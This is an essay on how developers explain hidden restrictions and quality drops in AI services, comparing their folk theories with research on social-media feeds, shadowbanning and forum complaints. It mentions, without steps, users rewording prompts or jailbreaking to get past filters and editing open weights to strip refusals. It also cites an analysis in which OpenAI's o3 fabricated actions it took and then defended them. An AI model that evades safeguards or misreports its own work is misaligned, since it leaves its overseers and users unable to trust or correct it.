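# What developers believe about hidden AI model restrictions, and how those beliefs affect safety

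## Folk theories and the hidden parts of an AI service

Many software developers now write code with AI models that they reach over the internet. The company that runs the service controls which model answers a request, what instructions the model received beforehand, how long it works on the problem, and which requests are blocked. Outsiders see little of this. When a model refuses a harmless request, or fails at a task it handled well last week, the developer has to guess why. Common guesses are that the company has "lobotomised" the model with safety training, "nerfed" it in an update, or "throttled" it to save computing power. These guesses affect safety because developers act on them. For example, a developer who blames safety training for a bad answer may look for a way round it.

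Such a guess is a folk theory, an informal explanation that people form of a system they cannot inspect, and then act on. The anthropologist Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term for theories that a group shares and that its members learn from daily experience or from one another. Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found that some thought of the thermostat as a valve, like a tap, so that turning it further produces heat faster. A thermostat is a switch that runs the furnace at a constant rate until the room reaches the chosen temperature. People who hold the valve theory turn the dial too far when they come home to a cold house, which does not make the furnace work any harder and wastes fuel if they forget to turn it down again.

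From a few small studies, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. It survives because it mostly works. For instance, it correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, which gives people a good reason to turn the heating down at night. It is also hard to talk people out of. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to change a spouse's mind.

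Kempton contrasted folk theories with the theories of specialists, which can make the term seem to imply ignorance. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation rather than the skill of the person giving it, and a researcher can hold informal and technical accounts at the same time. Lin's sense fits developers, because an expert programmer may know exactly how a language model generates text without knowing what the provider recently changed. Other researchers have studied folk theories of social media feeds, and Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study lay users' theories of chatbots.

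### From prompt to answer

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code) to fix a login test that has started failing.

The provider determined part of the answer months earlier, when it trained the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights stay the same while people use the model. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The provider then adjusts it with sample answers and human ratings, which give it both its helpful manner and its refusals. Lin stresses that this adjustment changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skill. Safety training can therefore affect more than refusals. One has to measure whether it makes a particular model worse at repairing login tests.

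The software around the model, known as the harness, sends it the developer's request along with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the earlier conversation, relevant files and a description of the available tools. A single line in the system prompt can affect the model's performance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described faults in its coding agent in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). It reported that an instruction to keep replies short lowered performance on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

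The harness also handles memory. A model can use only what is in its current input, which has a maximum length called the context window, so the harness has to keep some of the earlier work and drop the rest. A bug in this process can make a capable model seem forgetful. One such bug at Anthropic discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and users saw an agent that repeated itself and made odd choices.

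Reasoning effort is the setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally produces a better answer but takes more time and computing. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has five levels and also adjusts the depth of its reasoning to each prompt, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The default matters a great deal. Anthropic lowered it in Claude Code from high to medium, then added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer, but most users stayed on medium.

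Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse, can stop a request or send it to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that on the Fable models they check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. If a developer's project contains a script for testing password attacks, that file could set off a classifier even though the developer typed nothing suspicious. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request usually goes to a weaker model, with a notice. This is called fallback, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who call Fable from their own software get no fallback unless they configure it.

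Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a classifier it added later that month flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

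A request that passes still has to go to a particular machine. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that occurred at this stage. A routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long ones, which made the answers worse. Because the routing was "sticky", a developer who landed on the wrong server tended to stay on it, while a colleague might notice nothing. Another fault arose because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. They could produce different results for which next word was the most probable, and sometimes that word was dropped from consideration.

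Even when the service works properly, its answers depend partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software discards the least likely tokens, then draws one at random. The same request can therefore produce different bug fixes. Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125. If 100,000 developers each try three times, about 800 will see only failures, and each will have some reason to think the model has changed.

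Usage limits cap how much work a subscriber can request in a given period. They don't change individual answers, but they push people towards smaller models, lower effort and shorter sessions. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a small commentary blog, collected Reddit complaints from one week in August. One came from a paying ChatGPT user who reported hitting the five-hour limit on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in less than an hour.

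### Four kinds of cause

An AI service's answers can get worse for four broad reasons. The provider may have applied a safeguard, meaning a limit whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. It may have traded some quality for lower cost or higher speed. Something may have broken. Or the change may be on the user's side, where tasks have become harder, sessions longer or expectations higher. Only the first two are restrictions, because the provider imposes them on purpose. Answers also vary by chance, which makes the four causes harder to tell apart.

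In the login test example, the agent edits the wrong file, loses track of its plan and returns a shallow patch that still fails. Several different causes could have produced the same bad patch. A classifier may have flagged the password script and a weaker model taken over, with a notice that the developer missed in a long automated run. The provider may have lowered the default effort last week. A bug may have wiped the agent's earlier reasoning. Or the project may have tripled in size since the spring, so the file that matters no longer fits in the context window.

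*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a companion piece to *Behold Mythos!*, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering them. The provider may not know what is going wrong either. Anthropic found that neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its internal tests at first reproduced the problems that users were reporting in early 2026. Those problems turned out to have more than one cause, including the decision to lower the default effort for speed and the memory bug. The causes overlapped in time and affected different users on different dates, which made them hard to identify by looking for a single explanation.

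Some changes are hard to classify. Anthropic chose both to lower the default effort and to add the instruction about short replies, so in a sense both were deliberate. It is more useful to ask whether the company knew what it was giving up. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results, and it accepted that in return for shorter waits. It had found no loss in several weeks of testing the short-reply instruction, so the damage from that change was closer to a fault.

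### What the users' words assume

Developers who call a model "lobotomised" are blaming a safeguard, because they believe safety training has dulled a more capable model. They are right that safety training changes the weights themselves. But they usually also believe that removing the safety layer would recover a neutral, fully capable model underneath, which Lin counts among the six misconceptions. Lin argues that there is no neutral version to recover, because the original training data already carried its own norms and omissions.

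Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter its weights. Its political censorship sits partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Outside groups edited the weights and reported that the new versions answered the forbidden questions and largely kept the original's benchmark scores. This kind of training therefore changes the model itself, but not permanently. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell how much of a refusal comes from the weights and how much from a filter, so developers who call a model "lobotomised" can easily blame the weights for something a filter did. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic gives to selected partners. A Fable user whose debugging request gets blocked may well have run into a classifier that leaves the underlying model's abilities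 unchanged.

"Nerfed" comes from video games, where designers weaken an overpowered weapon in an update. Calling a model "nerfed" implies that the provider weakened it on purpose, most often to save money and sometimes for safety. People use the word about other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. For example, The AI Downside collected a complaint that DeepSeek's model was "nerfed" when reached through certain hosting companies. Chinese users have their own term, 降智, or "intelligence reduction".

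A developer's essay from the spring of 2026, *The Claude Code Nerf*, is a good example of an expert folk theory. It argues that the model's weights had not changed and that the problem lay in the layer between the model and the user, which fits what Anthropic later published. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, had calculated that a month of her own heavy use would cost $42,121 at list rates, compared with a $400 subscription, and the essay concludes that Anthropic could not afford to give such users full-strength reasoning. Anthropic's explanation was that high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The essay also complains that users got no advance notice, while Anthropic wrote that a dialog in the product had explained the change. The cost theory has some support, since Anthropic also listed stretching users' limits among the advantages of medium effort.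 But the essay had evidence of what changed and only inferred why, and the motive it inferred does not account for the memory bug.

Users who say a model is "throttled" assume that the provider is giving each answer less computing power to cut costs or speed up responses, typically when the service is busy. Anthropic denied this in 2025, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this. The lower default effort of March 2026 did reduce the computing used for many answers, but it applied at all hours, so a user who said "throttled" that month would have been right about the reduction but wrong to attribute it to a busy service.

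All three words imply that somebody did this on purpose, which rules out a fault or a change in the user's own work. The suspicion has some basis. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 on a safeguard that would weaken answers to certain requests about building AI models. The safeguard would do this without telling the user, a practice known as silent degradation. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison also posted.

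### From belief to effect on safety

Beliefs about restrictions could affect safety when a developer uses them to explain a model's odd behavior, then acts on that explanation in a way that makes somebody more or less safe. Similarly, someone in a cold house who believes a thermostat works like a valve may turn the dial too far and waste fuel.

A developer who reads a refusal as censorship may try a jailbreak, an attempt to get the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Mild attempts are hard to tell from ordinary use, since Anthropic itself advises people to edit a blocked message and try again. The developer may also switch to an uncensored model, an altered copy of an open-weight model made to refuse little or nothing. Someone who switches to avoid a few silly refusals also loses the refusals they would have agreed with, along with any classifiers the provider was running.

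Distrust is harder to observe. A developer who has dealt with dozens of false alarms may come to see every safeguard as cost-cutting or just for show, including those that stop real attacks. A wide safety margin produces false alarms by design, so it may add protection now but make developers less willing to accept later safeguards.

The remaining effect is good, because developers who suspect that something is wrong report it. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the faults of 2026. Even a mistaken theory can help. Someone who believes that the company is secretly cutting costs may keep careful logs to prove it and end up documenting a bug, much as someone who holds the valve theory turns the heating down at night for a mistaken reason and still saves fuel.

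Any step in this chain can fail. Many people complain that a model has been nerfed but keep using it as before, and others raise the effort setting or switch to a competitor with equally strict safeguards. The order can also be reversed, when someone who already wanted an unrestricted model later adopts the word "lobotomised" as a justification. That person's forum posts look the same as those of a sincerely frustrated developer, so a researcher would need an experiment, or records that follow the same people over time, to tell them apart.

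## Interviews and focus groups on how people explain hidden systems

Before chatbots became common, researchers interviewed social media users about how they thought their feeds worked. Most participants were not developers, but they faced a similar problem because a company decided what they saw and mostly did not disclose its rules.

### Facebook's hidden filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and income. Facebook's news feed shows only some of what a person's friends post. The researchers asked each participant whether a public story shared by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 thought it would, and did not know that Facebook filtered anything. When they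 missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled past it or had not visited often enough.

The researchers then showed each participant FeedVis, a tool that listed everything their friends had posted next to the posts Facebook had shown them. Some participants realised they had misread their friends. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted. Others had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they were not close, when the filter had probably hidden the posts.

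When these Facebook users noticed a gap, they suspected their friends or themselves because they had never heard of the filter. Developers have heard a great deal about safety training and usage limits, so when a model gives a bad answer, they can easily suspect the company and call the model "nerfed".

Of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Seven had reasoned that there was too much material for one feed. Those who knew were more active users, opening Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they mentioned that Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. A developer with good logs is in much the same position as these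 managers, who could see that some posts reached fewer people but still had to guess why.

Anger often faded once people saw what Facebook was hiding, much of which was chatter between friends that did not concern them. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter. On average, participants wanted to move only 17 per cent of the stories between "shown" and "hidden", although they wanted to change how much they saw of 43 per cent of their friends.

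The participants also explained how they thought the filter worked. A second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), reports ten folk theories, which Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists by name. In the Personal Engagement Theory, the more you interact with a friend, the more you see of their posts. One participant held a Format Theory, in which Facebook shows posts with photos to fewer people than plain-text posts. Believers in the Eye of Providence Theory thought Facebook was all-seeing and ultimately unknowable. In the Randomness Theory, Facebook picks some posts by chance.

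When asked how they would change their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories: Personal Engagement and the Control Panel Theory, in which the site's settings steer the feed. Eight participants could think of nothing to do. A theory seems to guide action only when it identifies something the person can change, so someone who thinks Facebook is unknowable has nothing to try. A developer who thinks a model has been "lobotomised" does have something to try, because the word implies that a better model lies behind the safety training and that the right prompt might reach it.

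### Where the theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied where people get their ideas about how feeds work. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, recruited on and around a university campus in the American Midwest, about whichever of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram they posted to most. Participants arranged cards naming factors such as likes or time of posting to show how they thought the platform decided who would see their posts. The interviewers then offered cards naming other factors and watched what participants did with them.

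Of the participants, 89 per cent drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. They also filled gaps by guessing at the company's motives. One participant reasoned that Instagram must favour celebrities because it earns money from them, and built that guess into a theory that also covered check-ins and how often people post.

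DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable, meaning that their holders readily revised them, and eight rigid. They could not classify the other three. People with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations and build long chains of inference on them, with little input from others. The participants who relied only on their own observations all had above-average internet skills. These two groups may not be the same people, and internet skill is very different from programming skill. Still, this suggests that an experienced developer who has watched a model closely for months could be harder to persuade than a casual user. The share of malleable theories may also be too high, because the interviewers introduced the new cards as factors that people often mention, which could have led participants to use them out of politeness.

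### From a surprise to a shared suspicion

These studies and later work on "shadowbanning", users' word for a platform quietly hiding their posts, suggest a common sequence of steps from a puzzling event to a settled belief. None of the studies followed the same people through the whole sequence, and people can skip steps or take them in a different order.

People usually start trying to explain a hidden system after it surprises them. Eslami and colleagues produced such a surprise in the laboratory with FeedVis, and DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research in which people discovered filtering because a close friend's post didn't appear. A developer might be surprised when a coding agent fails to fix a bug it fixed last week.

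People then often look for somebody's intention behind the event, as did the participant who reasoned from Instagram's revenue and the Facebook users who attributed missing posts to a friend's decision. But not everyone needs to do this. The 12 people who worked out that Facebook had a filter by comparing how much they saw of each friend did not need a theory of the company's motives.

Other people's accounts can turn a hunch into a conviction. One of DeVito and colleagues' participants had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became confident when her boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same. Agreement like this may feel like independent confirmation, even though one person is only repeating something he read. People whose income depends on a platform also pool what they know. *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic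 Gossip* (2019), based on an ethnography and interviews with ten full-time beauty vloggers, describes this as a collaborative effort.

Some people test their theories. Several of Eslami and colleagues' participants deliberately ignored certain friends to see less of them. A student in DeVito and colleagues' study noticed that Instagram search results seemed to depend on hashtags, began adding them to photos, and reported much more attention from friends in India. The student concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. The attention could have grown for other reasons, but the theory seemed to work, so the student had no reason to give it up. Instagram influencers sometimes run more careful tests, such as posting the same picture several times with different hashtags.

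A shared name makes a belief easier to pass on. *The shadow banning controversy* (Savolainen, 2022) analyses users' online discussions of shadow banning and treats the term as part of an "algorithmic folklore" that people spread informally and that can conflict with official accounts. People can apply the term to any drop in views, whether the cause is a penalty, a new ranking formula or a dull post, and "nerfed" covers at least as many different events.

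For *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied posts, blogs and videos about their dispute with the platform. Cotter argues that platforms can use their authority as the only party that knows the algorithm to deny what users have observed and make them doubt it, and calls this "black box gaslighting". Influencers can describe how a denial affected them, but they cannot know whether the company meant to confuse them. Cotter also warns that a platform's own account of its algorithm is only partly true.

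Much of the dispute over shadowbanning depends on how the word is defined. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* describes a report that drew on three dozen interviews with people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them and with platform staff who write moderation policies. Reddit and Twitter had both defined shadowbanning as making posts invisible to everyone except their author. Under that definition, a company could truthfully deny shadowbanning someone while showing their posts to far fewer people. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) explains that many platforms do this to content that comes close to breaking their rules. YouTube and Facebook have admitted it most clearly. The users were therefore right that platforms limit the reach of posts, though any one of them could be wrong about their own account.

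Anthropic's 2025 denial of throttling was similarly specific and did not rule out the lower default effort of 2026. A developer who remembers the denial as "they said they never weaken the model" will feel deceived when such a change becomes public.

Admitting a restriction may not be enough to restore trust. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* summarises research on marginalised users who suspected that platforms were suppressing their posts. Many felt frustrated and thought worse of the platforms. Samuel Mayworm, one of the researchers, recommends that companies explain why they suppress certain kinds of content instead of denying that they do it. Instagram later began telling users when it had made their posts ineligible for recommendation. *Sexy jail and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed pole dancers, who were among the first to complain of shadowbanning. It found that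 they learned from these notices that Instagram had detected a violation, but learned little about how to avoid another and had no meaningful way to put it right.

### How people explain chatbots

Most interview research on chatbots also concerns ordinary users. Participants in focus groups run by Li and colleagues formed theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what sort of thing it is, and what people can expect of it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", experimenting with the chatbot, and comparing it to familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used it.

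Comparisons can introduce assumptions. In interviews in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, a report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and resorted to human words such as "thinking". Developers have better technical terms available, but many still say "lobotomised", which assumes that the model has something like a brain and that someone deliberately damaged it.

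Users also differ over how the parts of a service fit together. The 21 interviews in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) revealed four mental models of chatbots and the services around them. A person who is wrong about which company handles a request may blame the wrong company.

*How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Di Lodovico et al., 2025) comes closest to comparing experts and novices. In the study, 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense and were then interviewed. Participants with a computer science background or long experience of such models saw the nonsense as an error, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. Some participants stopped seeing the model as a polite assistant and began to see it as something alien, or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

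Most developers would presumably agree with the experts here and see an error. But they could still look for an intention, because even a developer who thinks the model has no intentions knows that the company behind it does. A refusal, or a bug fix that is slightly worse than last week's, is also much easier to interpret as someone's decision than nonsense, which looks broken.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of hidden influence, "dark patterns", which are answers that steer users towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise have adopted. The definition includes unintended steering, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a behavior was designed or emerged in training. The researchers showed 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral answer, and asked what they noticed, how they would respond and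 who was responsible.

Participants easily spotted obvious problems such as commercial bias, overconfidence and privacy intrusions. They often missed flattery or long-windedness, or accepted it as how chatbots normally talk. They blamed the company and its developers, the model, or the user, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear. If developers notice things in the same way, they will complain loudly about an abrupt refusal but may overlook a restriction that makes answers only slightly worse. Noticing problems would be even harder for them in real use than it was for Shi and colleagues' participants, who could compare two answers side by side.

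The study most directly about developers is *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025). It began at a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled the misunderstandings they had seen among programmers. O'Brien and colleagues then sorted these into types and looked for them in 500 conversations about Python code. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to May 2024.

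The WildChat service could not search the web, run code or open files, so some of its users' mistaken expectations were easy to recognise. Users gave it web addresses as though it could visit them. O'Brien and colleagues also found signs that users expected it to run programs, produce images or other non-text output, and reach files on their own machines. People asking for help with a bug sometimes seemed not to realise what information about the error and their setup the model would need. Such users could easily mistake the effects of a missing feature or a prompt with too little detail for signs of a weakened model.

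The workshop also listed beliefs that the researchers could not find in the chats. One is that giving a model more material always improves its answer, when too much can crowd out what matters. Another is that a model keeps working after the conversation ends. One researcher knew of a user whose chatbot had promised to finish a task in several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going. Programmers in several earlier studies also thought that chatbots look up their answers in a database. Lin cites similar findings that users in general confuse generating text with searching for it.

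These chats are indirect evidence. WildChat is anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not tell professionals from beginners, and someone who pastes in a web address may only be testing what the model can do. The researchers therefore call their findings potential misconceptions. None of the studies above asked professional developers why they believed a company had restricted a model, so applying the findings to those developers takes some inference.

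### From social media to AI models

Developers can investigate in ways that a Facebook user cannot. They can resend a prompt, compare models and read logs that may record which model answered. These checks should, and sometimes do, make their theories more accurate.

Answers to the same prompt vary by chance, and programmers do not always expect this. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which students were "alarmed to find that resubmitting the same prompt could generate different programs." A few reruns can mislead even someone who does expect it. Suppose a developer suspects a nerf and runs a task ten times with an agent that normally succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed, the agent will still succeed six times or fewer in about one in eight such tests. If the success rate has fallen to 60 per cent, the agent will still succeed eight times or more in about one in six.

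Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 290 runs from before the change and 290 from after it. Few people save hundreds of results before they suspect a change. People also tend to start testing after an unusually bad day. Their next results will probably look better by chance alone, and they may conclude that the company has quietly reversed the change.

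FeedVis could show participants what Facebook was hiding because the researchers could fetch the missing posts. A developer usually has no way to get the answer that an older or less restricted version of a closed model would have given. The Facebook researchers also knew that a filter existed, so they could sort participants into those who knew about it and those who did not. With an AI model, an interviewer often does not know whether the provider changed anything that week, and so cannot tell whether a developer who blames the provider is right.

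Users can ask a chatbot about itself, which they could not do with a feed, but the answers are unreliable. One misconception that O'Brien and colleagues list is that a model cannot make things up when someone asks which model it is or why it wrote a piece of code. They quote an analysis of OpenAI's o3 model, which found that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and then defended the fabrications when users challenged it. A developer who asks a model whether its makers have weakened it will get a fluent reply, but the model normally has no record of how well it worked last week. The reply may just agree with the suspicion in the question, a kind of unfounded agreement that Shi and colleagues studied. Users can then share a screenshot of it on a forum as an admission that the model was weakened.

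### How far interviews can go

Interviews are useful for showing how a person comes to explain an event. DeVito and colleagues traced one participant's confidence back through her boyfriend to a Reddit post, a connection that a questionnaire would almost certainly have missed.

Interviews and focus groups are poor at showing how common a belief is. DeVito and colleagues found that 61 per cent of their 28 participants had malleable theories. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 per cent, and in fact they were young people from around one campus. Surveys are better for this purpose. A report described by Tech Policy Press found that nearly one in ten US social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them at some point.

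Surveys can also partly capture the theories themselves. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. They grouped the metaphors into underlying theories with a second sample of 1,547 people, and repeated the grouping with a third of 1,597. But questions simple enough for a large poll can miss most of people's reasoning. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults, in which 86 per cent correctly chose writing and answering questions with text as what chatbots do. Someone can answer that correctly and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

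Interviews are also weak evidence that a belief causes action. Eslami and colleagues emailed their 40 participants two to six months after the sessions, and 30 replied. Of those, 83 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they "liked". One woman had stopped using the site because she felt it had lied to her. Most of the rest were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before. This fits the idea that learning about a hidden filter changes behavior, but the researchers had no comparison group, relied on self-reports, and got no reply from a quarter of the participants. They also asked directly whether the study had changed anything, which may have prompted some people to say it had. An experiment that gives different explanations to randomly chosen groups can test cause and effect more directly.

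## What users say in forums about restricted and worsening models

On Reddit and X, people describe a refusal or a bad answer within hours, in their own words, and argue about the cause. An interviewer usually hears about such events much later and chooses the questions. Several researchers have collected thousands of these posts. The posts come only from people who cared enough to write, most of whom are ordinary users rather than developers.

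### Blocked requests in creative work

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared what companies tell users about blocked requests with what users say happened to them. They first read the published rules of 14 online tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney.

All 14 tools had rules against bypassing their restrictions, but the companies explained little about how those restrictions worked. Seven mentioned automatic filters and five mentioned human reviewers, often without technical detail. Only five clearly described a way to appeal without a legal dispute, and most of those appeals were for lost account access rather than blocked prompts or pictures. Three invited feedback from users who disagreed with a block. The image generator DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred picture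 to try a different prompt.

The researchers then searched seven Reddit communities, covering six of the tools, for words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse". They found 5,185 posts and kept the 1,123 relevant ones, which had 33,465 comments. They drew a random sample of 130 of these posts, with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each one. All the posts were about creative tasks, such as writing a story or making a picture, and none were about programming. They also date from October 2024 or earlier, before Anthropic released Claude Code.

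People posted examples of all six tools blocking things like pornography, scams and hate speech, and some users of three of the tools said they appreciated the filters. One was glad that nobody could use ChatGPT to fake pictures as evidence of adultery.

Gao and colleagues describe far more discussion of harmless requests that a tool blocked, and users had several folk theories about why. Many believed that image generators had a list of banned words, though no company had published one. One ChatGPT user found it hard to ask for a portrait and thought that "headshot" was banned because of its violent meaning. Other users reasoned that image generators work partly by chance, so a harmless prompt can produce a picture that triggers a filter. Some of the companies wrote in their policies that they check the output as well as the prompt, which fits this theory.

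Users formed more suspicious theories when a model refused some requests but allowed similar ones. A user of Microsoft's Copilot could get a picture of the comic-book heroes Nightwing and Starfire getting married, but not one of Batman and Catwoman. One ChatGPT user suspected that the rules differed by account, because the model kept refusing friends who were always trying to break it but allowed 95 per cent of the user's own attempts. Another user could not include the names of Elon Musk or the podcaster Joe Rogan in a prompt, though other famous names worked, and blamed the developers' personal bias.

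Gao and colleagues think that most of the inconsistency came from chance and from biases in the filtering algorithms. They base this on earlier research and did not rerun the users' prompts, so they could not rule out secret rules for particular accounts or names.

Users respond differently depending on which theory they believe. Those who think certain words are banned will look for synonyms, and those who blame chance will try the same prompt again. Those who blame the developers' bias can do little except complain or leave.

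The tools gave users little information for choosing between these theories, often only a general notice that they had broken a policy. Some users asked the chatbot why and got nonsensical explanations. One user theorized that ChatGPT makes these explanations up, and Gao and colleagues share that view.

Some people gave up, including a former user of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, who had received so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas. Others experimented with wording. One ChatGPT user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up much of their message allowance. Users also discussed using jailbreaks to get around false alarms, though Gao and colleagues do not report how many had tried one. Appeals could be slow or unhelpful. One user waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account, and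 a Midjourney user who appealed got an automatic reply repeating that the prompt probably broke the rules.

A user who rewords a blocked message ten times learns how to get past the filter, whether or not the original request was harmless. The company may see only a series of attempts that looks like an attack. With a working appeal process, the user would report the false alarm instead of learning to get around the filter.

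### Mistaking training for a filter

Some writers in these threads complained about moderation even though their tool had not refused anything. They had asked for a story or an argument and received something bland and positive that avoided any debatable view. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training that steers the model towards widely accepted opinions, rather than to a moderation system.

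Calling a model "lobotomised" can lead users to blame training for the effects of a filter. The opposite mistake, blaming a filter for the effects of training, can also lead them to the wrong remedy. Rewording a prompt can get it past a filter that reacts to particular words, but it will help less if training has made the model favour cheerful endings. In that case, a writer might do better with detailed instructions about tone, or with a different model.

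Gao and colleagues offered this diagnosis as a comment on the complaints and did not test it. To test it, they would have needed to know what each company's filters did with each request. The writers who complained couldn't find this out either, since a filter that rewrites or softens an answer could produce the same bland story.

It is unclear how much of this applies to programming. Developers can often tell whether code works by running it, while novelists have no similar test for whether a chapter is dull. But developers also encounter filters that react to words with two meanings, since "kill", "inject" and "attack" are ordinary terms in software, as "headshot" is in photography. They also have reason to keep rewording a blocked request if that is quicker than asking the company to review it.

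### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for well over a year. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. Because OpenAI had removed it openly, much of the campaign was about losing the model rather than about hidden restrictions. But users also objected to hidden changes, especially after OpenAI confirmed in September that it was switching some emotional conversations to other models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

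*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it as a tool. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

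Lai also used lists of words and phrases to test whether people who wrote about losing their choice of model protested differently from others. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. Mentioning the loss was not clearly linked to expressions of grief or betrayal. The link with rights language was strongest in posts with words like "forced" or "imposed". About half of those posts used it, but there were only 31 of them. People who already saw this as a matter of rights may also have been more likely to write "forced", so losing the choice may not have caused this kind of protest.

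*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to code. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one in dispute, to give each post at most one main theme.

Only 7.91 per cent of the posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to how the model was set up. Another 15.30 per cent were mainly about OpenAI's response to the controversy and whether users could trust the company. A further 14.89 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, and almost 23 per cent did not fit any theme.

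Wu coded each type of demand separately, and a post could include more than one. Users asked the company to disclose or explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility in 12,748 posts, and asked for continued access to GPT-4o in 11,613. They opposed changes to the model's behavior, including routing and safety mechanisms, in 5,746 posts. Users mostly gave practical reasons in these posts. They said that nothing else was an adequate replacement in 39 per cent of them, praised the way GPT-4o interacted with them in 30 per cent, and appealed to users' rights in only 15 per cent.

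People who objected to these changes complained more often about the results than about the company's right to make them. A safeguard that did less damage to ordinary conversations might therefore have met less opposition. Wu did not test this, and people do not always post their real reasons.

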